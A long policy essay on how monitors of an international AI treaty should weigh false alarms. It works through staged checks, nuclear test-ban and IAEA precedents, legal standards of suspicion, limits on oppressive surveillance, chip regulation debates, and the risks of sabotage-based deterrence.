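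How strongly a report suggests a violation depends on how often innocent sites are reported. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 sites is in violation, and that each year a violating site has a 10% chance of being reported, while an innocent site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported because of a mistake, a grudge or a hoax. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the probability of a violation from 0.01% to about 9%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

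Details the monitor can check are much stronger evidence. Suppose the report includes serial numbers that match chips missing from sales records, and that such a match appears in half of true reports but only 2% of false ones. The chance of a violation then rises to about 71%. A second report from a colleague may add little if both people heard the same rumour.

Rewards would encourage more people to come forward but could also attract false reports. If a reward doubled the chance of a true report to 20% but made false ones ten times as common, a report without checkable details would indicate a violation only 2% of the time. The monitor might still offer rewards, because it would learn of twice as many violations and could start with the reports it could check. A hostile government could also send in false reports about its rivals, which is another reason to give little weight to a report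 that nobody can check.

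## Turning an alarm into a finding

Nearly all the alarms in the preceding sections would be false, so a monitor needs a cheap way to clear innocent sites without also clearing a violator. It also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a finding, the formal conclusion that someone broke the rule. The usual approach is to check in stages, starting with steps that cost little and disturb nobody, and to inspect only the sites those steps can't clear.

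### Five steps

In the example of 10,000 sites with one violator, the detector has a 99% chance of flagging the violator and also flags about 100 innocent sites. The table shows what happens to these sites over four more checks. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent.

| Step | Innocent sites still suspect after this step | Violators still suspect after this step | Innocent sites left | Chance that the violator is still a suspect | Chance that a remaining site is the violator |
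|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1% | 99% | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Remote check of images, power records and chip sales | 20% | 95% | 20 | 94% | 4% |
| Question to the operator | 25% | 90% | 5 | 85% | 14% |
| Further data, such as job logs and re-run jobs | 20% | 95% | 1 | 80% | 45% |
| Inspection | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 76% | 94% |

Inspectors visit about two sites instead of 101. Asking the operator resolves many of the alarms with little effort, because an honest operator can often explain a jump in power use with a permit or a customer contract. The monitor has to verify the explanation, since a violator will have one ready too.

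But every step is another chance to clear the violator by mistake. No single step here misses more than 10% of violators, but together they miss 24%. A monitor should therefore keep the files on cleared sites and reopen them if new evidence arrives.

### When two checks count as one

Two checks that each have a likelihood ratio of 100 can together raise the probability of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about even odds, if their errors are independent. Suppose each check flags every violator and 1% of innocent sites, but some innocent sites set off both checks for the same reason, such as a lawful computing job that resembles training. The table shows the effect of these shared false alarms among a million sites, 100 of which are in violation.

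| Share of each check's false alarms due to the shared cause | Innocent sites that fail both checks | Chance that a site failing both is in violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 198 | 34% |
| 10% | 1,081 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,025 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

Even a 1% overlap nearly doubles the number of innocent sites that fail both checks. With a 50% overlap, the second check only doubles the odds. A cruder check with a likelihood ratio of 20 would multiply them by 20 if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. After an alarm from a power meter, for example, a monitor may learn more by comparing the site's chips with sales records than by taking a second, more precise power reading.

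### The missile-warning false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US missile-warning centre in Colorado, the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations that would have detected real missiles, and none had detected any. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. That system fed the screens at all three sites, so the agreement between them was no evidence of a real attack.

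In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms, three days apart. The chip inserted other numbers into routine test messages that should have shown zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the screens showed conflicting information, which suggested a fault, and the sensors again detected no missiles.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that, over 18 months, officers had held 3,703 routine conferences about warning signals and 147 more to judge whether a possible threat was real. Only a handful of cases went beyond those conferences.

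The officers had little time, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. A large training run takes much longer, so an AI monitor normally has time for several rounds of checks. It would lose that time if it discovered the run only near the end, or if the operator could stall each request for information.

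### Three inspections or seven

During the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the main technical problem was that an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that negotiators at first accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so every distant station should first record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake should first produce a downward movement at some stations. Background noise hid this difference when signals were weak. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unidentified events.

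In 1958, experts expected 20 to 100 seismic events a year worldwide that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. In 1959, a US Air Force seismologist raised the estimate to between 700 and 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the true number in those two countries was about zero.

The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union in 1960 and had lowered its request to seven by February 1963, according to Time magazine. The Soviets offered two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought any more would amount to spying. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

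US data from 1962 suggested 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size then under discussion. As a rough calculation, if there were 15 events and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing events at random would have a 20% chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 47% chance with seven. If two were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 37% with three inspections and 73% with seven.

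The inspectors could not have used the whole quota freely, either. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the US negotiator's objection that one of the three inspections would have to stay in reserve almost until the end of the year, leaving only two for use before then. Otherwise the Soviets could have tested without risk of inspection after the third one.

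Rules for dismissing suspicious events without a visit could also dismiss real explosions. In 1960 the Soviets proposed excluding events more than 60 kilometres deep and limiting each search to 200 square kilometres. In December 1961 the United States exploded a nuclear device 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, so the proposed rules would have classed it as an earthquake. The true location also fell outside the area that inspectors could have searched.

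Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963, and the treaty signed that summer did not ban underground tests. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Yet by the late 1960s seismology had reached the capability the United States had wanted in 1963. An AI treaty could avoid basing a fixed inspection quota on early guesses by tying the number of inspections to the number of alarms that remain unexplained each year.

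### How test-ban analysts handle alarms today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Software combines signals from several stations into possible events, which analysts then review. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 587,407 events from the software's first automatic list between 2013 and 2023. Analysts had rejected 58% of them.

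Analysts reject a smaller share of the third list, which the software produces about five hours later with more data. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million events on that list between 1999 and 2023, and 945,000 events that analysts saved. The saved events include some that the software missed and analysts added, about 17–21% of the total according to Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*. Without those additions, analysts saved about 60% of the list and rejected roughly 40%.

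Analysts spot many false events by checking which stations should have detected a real event but did not. When Cohen and colleagues gave a simple classifier this kind of information, it removed 59% of the false events while keeping 95% of the real ones. A similar classifier without this information removed only 35%. People monitoring AI development could use the same reasoning. If a suspected 100 MW data centre is real, there should also be evidence of cooling equipment, chip deliveries and power use. If all of these are missing, the alarm is probably false.

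Careful review does not recover every event the detector missed. In a test in the western United States, *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) found that the human-reviewed list of seismic events contained almost no false events but included only 9% of the events in a reference catalogue. A more sensitive automatic system detected 33%, but only 14% of the events it reported were real.

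Even real events are almost never violations. Analysts published 760,000 events between 1999 and 2023, and the only known nuclear explosions in that time were North Korea's six tests, about 1 in 127,000 events. In *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect 65–70% of events to remain on the list after automatic screening for natural and other non-nuclear causes. The organisation can publish such a list without accusing anyone because governments judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

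### Nuclear material that doesn't add up

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to make bombs. Operators measure what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains. Any difference between the amount that should remain and the amount measured is called "material unaccounted for", and some difference is normal because measurements are never exact. Before running its statistical test, the IAEA sets the chance of a false alarm, usually at a low value such as 1%, to limit how many false alarms it has to investigate.

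A lower false-alarm rate allows larger diversions to escape notice. Cochran's critical assessment, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), puts the usual discrepancy at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5–1% of the material they process. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the standard deviation of its measurement error is 0.5% of that, or 40 kg, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at about 93 kg. Diverting 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, would then raise an alarm only 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% when nothing is diverted.

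The IAEA therefore uses other evidence, including cameras, seals and swabs. Cochran quotes a review of enrichment plants by Marvin Miller, who says swabs have greatly increased confidence that the IAEA can detect illicit uranium enrichment at declared plants, because particles are hard to contain. Swabs and the accounts also have different sources of error.

When the IAEA finds an anomaly in the accounts, it starts an inquiry. It looks for mistakes in the measurements and records and asks the country to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the IAEA can consult the country about a special inspection, which involves more visits or wider access than routine inspections. The IAEA's board, whose members are governments, makes the formal finding that a country has broken its agreement, and it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

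Such a procedure can take longer than the violation. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, while the agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month. Cochran argues that neither period leaves enough time for diplomacy.

### Inspections that states seldom request

Treaties often allow an inspection when a violation is suspected, but governments rarely ask for one. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, no state requested a challenge inspection. The IAEA used its power to seek special inspections only twice in its first 60 years. Romania invited one in 1992, after a change of government, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

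Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international institution's inspectors 47% of the time. These institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

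Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected country has a powerful ally. They propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) provides some evidence that a lower political barrier helps. It notes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in countries whose agreements make such investigations easier.

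Whether it is feasible to inspect after every alarm depends on the test that raises the alarms. The day-long power test described earlier would raise about 365 false alarms a year across 1,000 facilities. Inspecting after each one is conceivable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. A test applied separately to every five-minute window would lead to about 2,900 inspections a day. It would make more sense to inspect only if remote checks and the operator's answers had not explained an alarm by a fixed deadline.

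Hiring inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Inspections expose secrets

A government may refuse an inspection even if it is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it gives the other side a military advantage. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no forbidden weapons to hide, but obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow its government.

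Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of a violation than it seems. If 90% of violators would refuse, but so would 30% of lawful military sites, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 3. It can justify further investigation but not, by itself, a finding.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring never mistakes compliance for cheating. False alarms worsen the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets, because inspectors see secrets at many innocent sites for each violation they uncover. Daley adds that progress in AI will let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data, so better detection may also make access riskier for those inspected. Opponents of an agreement can then use any remaining uncertainty to demand even more intrusive checks.

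The best reply is that governments have accepted such risks before. Baker points out that nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He thinks secure ways of checking AI chips without revealing data or software could reduce the secrecy problem to a level states have already tolerated. He also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, although an undetected failure would not appear in that record.

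Checking in stages also protects secrets. In the example at the start of this section, inspectors enter one innocent site on average instead of 100. At that site, they could count chips and re-run jobs on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match. This would not satisfy a government that considers the number or location of its chips secret.

### False alarms as cover

An operator can exploit false alarms by causing them deliberately. Suppose a data centre regularly runs a lawful job that looks like training and sets off the detector on 97% of days. Inspectors investigate the first few alarms, find nothing and start dismissing the rest. If the operator then starts forbidden training that raises an alarm on 99% of days, each alarm has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. The inspectors are right to consider the alarm uninformative, but they can no longer monitor the site.

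Raising the alarm threshold for that site would reward the operator. The monitor should instead switch to a check that still works while the lawful job is running, such as re-running a sample of declared jobs. It can also require the operator to schedule jobs that interfere with monitoring in advance or run them on separate chips.

A second defence is to investigate some alarms that staff would otherwise dismiss. If inspectors fully investigate a random 10% of them, a violation that causes 30 such alarms has a 96% chance of being fully investigated at least once. This works only if operators cannot tell which alarms inspectors will choose, and if inspectors do not start by assuming that the usual explanation is correct.

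Violators can exploit the grounds on which a monitor dismisses alarms. Cohen and colleagues kept an event's location out of the final inputs to their seismic classifier, although including it might have improved the results. If the software learned to dismiss events from a particular region, a state could test its weapons there. Similarly, if an AI monitor routinely dismissed alarms from universities or cryptocurrency mines, violators could hide AI development there.

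### Random inspections

Random inspections do not depend on an alarm, so a violator cannot avoid them by defeating the detector, and choosing a site does not imply that anyone suspects it. The IAEA distinguishes random inspections, whose dates it picks by chance, from unannounced ones, which give the state no warning. At plants that make nuclear fuel, it combines random timing with short notice. Operators send regular declarations to a "mailbox", and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find at the plant. AI companies could likewise declare their computing jobs before learning which sites inspectors will visit.

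Choosing at random from all sites is a poor way to find a single violator among many. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is a violator, a detector flags 80% of violators and 10% of innocent sites, and inspectors can visit 50 sites a year. They have a 5% chance of visiting the violator that year if they choose at random from all 1,000 sites, and a 40% chance if they choose at random from the roughly 100 flagged sites.

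But a monitor that visits only flagged sites will never find a violator that has learned to evade the detector. Moving ten of the 50 visits to randomly chosen unflagged sites would give the monitor about a 1% chance of catching such a violator, but would reduce its chance of catching an ordinary one from 40% to 32%.

Random inspections are more useful when there are few sites. In the inspection game described earlier, a 20% chance of a visit each year was just enough to deter a violation. Reaching that rate would take ten visits a year for 50 very large data centres, 200 for 1,000 sites and 6,000 for 30,000.

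## Which error rates are workable and which are oppressive

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor does after an alarm. Hundreds of false alarms a year are tolerable if each leads only to a request for job records, but even one is hardly tolerable if it leads a government to bomb a data centre. Three tests quantify what is acceptable, based respectively on the inspectors' capacity, the alarms' precision, and the harm done by each kind of mistake.

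### Three tests

The capacity test limits false alarms to the number that inspectors can check. If they can make K checks a year among N monitored units, then roughly

f ≤ K / N

If inspectors can make 50 visits a year and there are 1,000 data centres, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 5% per site per year, or slightly less if they must also visit the real violators. If the monitor instead judged each site every five minutes, it would make about 105 million judgments a year, and inspectors could handle only one false alarm in every 2 million judgments.

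Inspectors may be able to check every alarm and still find that nearly all are false. The precision test therefore sets a minimum share, q, of alarms that must be true. Rearranging the precision formula from the first section gives

f ≤ πs(1 − q) / (q(1 − π))

If 1 in 10,000 sites is in violation, the detector flags 90% of violators, and at least half the alarms must be true, then f, the share of compliant sites it flags, can be at most about 9 in 100,000. An easier rule to remember is that if at least a share q of alarms must be true, the monitor can raise at most (1 − q)/q false alarms for each true one. That is 19 false alarms per true one if q is 5%, one if q is 50%, and about one for every hundred true alarms if q is 99%.

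The cost test shows how large q should be. Let H be the harm of acting against an innocent party, and L the loss prevented by acting against a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is p, acting does an expected harm of (1 − p)H and prevents an expected loss of pL. It is worthwhile only if

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose that closing a data centre for a week costs an innocent operator $10 million, and that closing a violator's data centre prevents a loss of $990 million. The monitor should then close any site with more than a 1% chance of being in violation.

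L is easy to overstate because it should include only the loss that a gentler response would fail to prevent. If sending inspectors first would prevent $950 million of the same loss, an immediate closure prevents only another $40 million. The required probability then rises from 1% to 20%.

The monitor should also apply the cost test to each case, because precision is an average across all alarms. In the bell-curve example from the first section, 1% of alarms are true when the false-alarm rate is 1%. But a site that only just reaches that threshold has a score that is equally common among violators and innocent sites. Its chance of being the violator is still 1 in 10,000, as it was before the alarm. If the monitor closed every flagged site because closure was justified on average, it would close some sites whose scores were no evidence of a violation.

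### From a data request to an attack

The table applies the tests to five responses of increasing severity. It assumes that one of 1,000 facilities and ten of 100,000 researchers are in violation, that screening flags 90% of violators each year, and that the monitor responds to every alarm the same way. Each year, the monitor can make 500 data requests and 50 inspections at facilities, send 5,000 written requests to researchers, and interview 500 of them. The ratios of H to L are invented, and anyone proposing a real scheme would have to justify their own ratios.

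| Response | H : L | Required chance of guilt | Highest tolerable f, per facility per year | False alarms at facilities a year | Highest tolerable f, per researcher per year | Researchers falsely flagged a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data request | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Inspection or interview | 1 : 19 | 5% | 1.7% | 17 | 0.17% | 171 |
| Shutdown or suspension from work | 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.09% | 0.9 | 0.009% | 9 |
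| Listing or arrest | 9 : 1 | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Sabotage or attack | 99 : 1 | 99% | 0.0009% | 0.009 | not applicable | not applicable |

Capacity determines the limit in the first row, and the required chance of guilt determines the limits in the others. The day-long power test described earlier would raise about 365 false alarms a year, which is acceptable for triggering data requests but about 20 times too many for inspections. A polygraph that flags 16% of innocent people would have a false alarm rate about 90 times too high for deciding whom to interview.

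No single detector comes near the error rates in the bottom rows, but a monitor that confirms alarms in stages only needs the combined error rate of all its steps to meet the limit. The five-step example in the previous section reached 94% precision, which under these assumptions would justify a listing but not an attack.

The limits also depend on a base rate that nobody knows. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 1,000 facilities is in violation, the tolerable false alarm rate for inspections falls from 1.7% to 0.17%, or fewer than two false alarms a year. A new monitor should therefore begin with responses that do little harm if its estimate of the base rate is badly wrong.

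### Legal standards of suspicion

Courts similarly require stronger evidence for more serious actions. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to turn these standards into percentages, but many federal judges did so in a survey published by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff in 1982. Their answers averaged roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion, 45% for probable cause and 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. By that measure, an alarm with a precision of 1% would not justify even a brief stop.

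Even a high probability of wrongdoing may not justify detaining someone, because reasonable suspicion requires specific facts about that person. If 40% of the chips sold through one port were smuggled, that figure alone would arguably not be enough to detain a particular buyer there.

Businesses in closely regulated industries have less protection from searches. US inspectors can visit mines and gun dealers without a warrant or any sign of wrongdoing, if the law limits where and when they can inspect. A treaty could put licensed data centres in the same position. An inspection based on a 5% chance of guilt might then be lawful at a data centre, while a search of a researcher's home on the same evidence would not be.

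European courts ask whether a measure that interferes with rights is suitable for its purpose, necessary and proportionate. These requirements correspond fairly closely to the terms of the cost test. A measure is unsuitable if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with the behaviour detection programme at US airports. It is unnecessary if a gentler measure would prevent the same loss, which makes L nearly zero. Proportionality is a comparison of H with L. But courts also treat some rights as limits that no benefit can outweigh, and the formula cannot represent such limits.

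### Measuring oppression

Monitoring can pass the capacity test and still be oppressive. To judge whether it is, a reviewer needs to know how many innocent people it affects, how deeply and for how long, whether some groups bear more of the burden, how much lawful work it discourages, and whether people can get mistakes corrected. The table gives invented results for a yearly screening of 100,000 researchers with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

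| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Innocent people affected | 2,000 a year |
| Depth and length of the intrusion | Loss of access to work for 60 days each, or about 330 person-years in total |
| Uneven burden | 11% of one national group flagged, and 1% of everyone else |
| Lawful work discouraged | 5,000 researchers each abandon a permitted project |
| Chance of redress | Half learn why the monitor flagged them; a quarter clear their names within 30 days |

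Treatment can be very unequal even when the overall rate is 2%. If the national group in the table makes up a tenth of all researchers, its members account for 1,100 of the 2,000 false alarms. Assuming errors are independent from year to year, 69% of its innocent members would come under suspicion at least once in ten years, compared with about 10% of everyone else.

The discouraged researchers do not appear in any count of false alarms, although in this example they outnumber the people who were flagged. Chilling effects are hard to measure because people seldom announce what they have decided not to do. One approach is to compare behaviour before and after people learn about surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. This is good evidence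 that surveillance can discourage lawful reading, though news events also affect what people look up. Those monitoring AI development could compare the number of projects started in monitored fields with the number in similar unmonitored ones.

Calling a monitoring scheme oppressive requires judging how much of each burden is too much. A treaty could make that judgment in advance by setting a limit for each burden, such as no more than 30 days of restrictions without a hearing. A scheme would count as oppressive if it exceeded any limit, or if a less burdensome scheme would catch as many violators. Separate limits matter because if the burdens were averaged, a low number of false alarms would hide a case like Rahinah Ibrahim's, in which one mistake took nine years to correct.

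### How much catastrophic stakes can justify

All these limits seem to stop applying if the loss from a missed violation is large enough. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers technologies so destructive and easy to use that a few people could devastate civilisation. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, so a government would have to stop every one of them before they acted.

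Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do this. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would look for suspicious activity, and officers would review what it flagged. He calculated that the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

Such a system could pass the capacity test. If it raised one false alarm per person per year among 8 billion people, officers would have about 22 million alarms to review each day. At five minutes each, the reviews would take around 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Their pay would be a small part of a budget of about $1.1 trillion. But even if the system flagged all 8,000 would-be attackers, only about one alarm in a million would be true.

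Bostrom also mentioned a policy of jailing anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He predicted that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A 1% threshold implies that preventing an attack is worth 99 times the harm of jailing an innocent person.

That is surprisingly cautious compared with the cost test. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and jailing an innocent person is as bad as one death. The test then recommends jailing anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker. If more than one person in a million is an attacker, a randomly chosen person exceeds that threshold, so the test recommends jailing everyone.

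This supports the objection that high enough stakes would justify anything. The calculation is wrong partly because it is done one person at a time, and jailing everybody would itself destroy civilisation. It also leaves out gentler measures. Bostrom notes that a government might only keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment, or make only people on a list wear the tags. If such a measure would prevent nearly every attack, jail would add little, so justifying it would require a higher probability of guilt.

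A second objection is that surveillance powers carry catastrophic risks of their own. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce the risk of human extinction and could even increase it. If catastrophe is possible with or without monitoring, the size of the catastrophes is not enough to decide between the two. Their probabilities also matter, and nobody has good estimates of them. If monitoring lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by two, it makes the world more dangerous.

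The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, so repressive monitoring could raise the risk by creating the attackers it is meant to find. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how common it is. Even if it is common, it matters less for AI as long as a violation requires thousands of chips, which a lone embittered person is unlikely to have.

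Bostrom anticipated much of this criticism. He warned that surveillance could protect despots, impose a majority's views on everyone else and make people guarded and conventional. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed these dangers, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a defender of Bostrom made the same point, and Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording had been sloppy.

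Bostrom's best reply is that a government might have only days to respond to a dangerous discovery, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. He suggests building the capacity early, leaving most of it unused, and requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can switch it on. He acknowledges that this still creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis.

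For AI, the argument supports much less monitoring than the Panopticon. Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with dangers that come from a few powerful actors, usually states. He thinks it is less clear that domestic surveillance would help with these, and says it might even make conflict between states worse. As long as dangerous training takes a large data centre, high stakes are a poor reason to watch everybody, but a good reason to inspect data centres on weak evidence, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm.

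### Is regulating chips surveillance of the public?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar distinction in his July 2026 defence of Plan A, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He points out that the plan's chip rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register, accept inspections and keep records, much as US companies do when they make or sell addictive medicines such as Xanax. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries by strictness of regulation, and have little effect on most people's freedom.

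By the measures of oppression above, this argument is largely convincing for now. The rules would affect a limited number of companies, most of the information would be about equipment, and a firm has lawyers to contest a mistake. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones don't contain one.

Alexander also considers whether someone could train a powerful model on consumer devices instead. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would require 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to enlist secretly. If production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

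These estimates hold only if the computing needed for a dangerous model stays the same. If it keeps falling by two-thirds each year, training a model as capable as today's frontier models would take 0.2–0.4% of today's phones and computers in three years, and 0.02–0.04% in five. In a little over ten years, a run that now needs 80,000 H100s for a year would need about one H100 for a year. By then, a monitor relying on chips would have to watch small businesses and perhaps homes.

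The trend may not continue that long. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so limits on chips could slow it. Linking millions of slow devices is also very inefficient, and Alexander notes that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A contributor to a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* agrees with the plan that small laboratories are unlikely to avoid needing huge computing power, because about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on scale. But the contributor calls this an important crux, and MIRI found evidence against it: two-thirds of recent innovations needed fewer than 16 H100s. Alexander's argument is therefore strong for a temporary agreement about large data centres and much weaker for a permanent one.

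Monitoring how people use AI raises a more immediate privacy problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that taps inside data centres would make it technically easy for governments to read almost everything that passes through an AI model. The plan calls for some services to keep no record of users' conversations, but it would cap the computing used for fully unrecorded consumer services at 100,000 H100-equivalents while allowing up to 100 billion for services without this protection. The critique also argues that little in the plan would stop governments from dropping the privacy rules and keeping the taps.

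One of the plan's creators replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use went unrecorded. If so, the plan should allow that larger share from the start, because this would reduce the intrusion while only slightly weakening the ability to detect violations.

Alexander partly answers such worries by pointing out that AI companies already watch their users. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned his account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. This was a missed violation, but it doesn't prove that the threshold for alerting the police was too high. The right threshold depends on how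 many harmless users write similar things and what the police would do about them. If there were 1,000 such users for each attacker, a brief visit to each might be worthwhile, but arresting them all would not.

A monitor may also have to accept some misses to preserve an agreement. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would reach the plan's benchmark for highly capable AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. If stricter monitoring halved the first risk but caused enough disputes to raise the second by ten percentage points, it would probably do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

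### When the response is sabotage

False alarms do the most harm when a state responds with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence and give its owner lasting dominance, or to escape human control. They argue that this deterrence already exists by default because such projects are so easy to sabotage.

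"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. It recommends inspections and other forms of transparency so that states don't attack data centres that merely run consumer services. A state would have to distinguish forbidden training from lawful work in a rival's data centres reliably enough to justify an attack.

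*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of how this could fail. In its scenario, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. Arnold adds that each side may attack early because it expects the other to do so. A low opinion of the rival's intelligence services would make this worse, since a complying state can't count on the rival to recognise that it is complying.

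The cost test shows how much depends on the risk of retaliation. Suppose that a forbidden project has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a strike would prevent it 80% of the time. Striking a guilty project then removes 40 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that any strike, justified or not, has a chance w of starting an equally disastrous war. Ignoring other damage, H is w and L is 0.4 − w, so a state should strike only if

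p > w / 0.4

If the risk of war is 10%, the state needs to be only 25% sure that the project is forbidden before striking. If the risk is 30%, the state needs to be 75% sure, and at 40% or more it should never strike. These thresholds are lower than the 99% in the table of responses because this example assumes much higher stakes for a missed violation. Two governments could easily choose different values and disagree about whether the same evidence justified an attack.

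Even a low error rate becomes dangerous over time. If each of two rivals has a 2% chance per year of a false alarm serious enough to prompt an attack, and the chances are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, an act that both sides know will bring a response. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether either rival could even tell that the other was approaching superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the current MAIM proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

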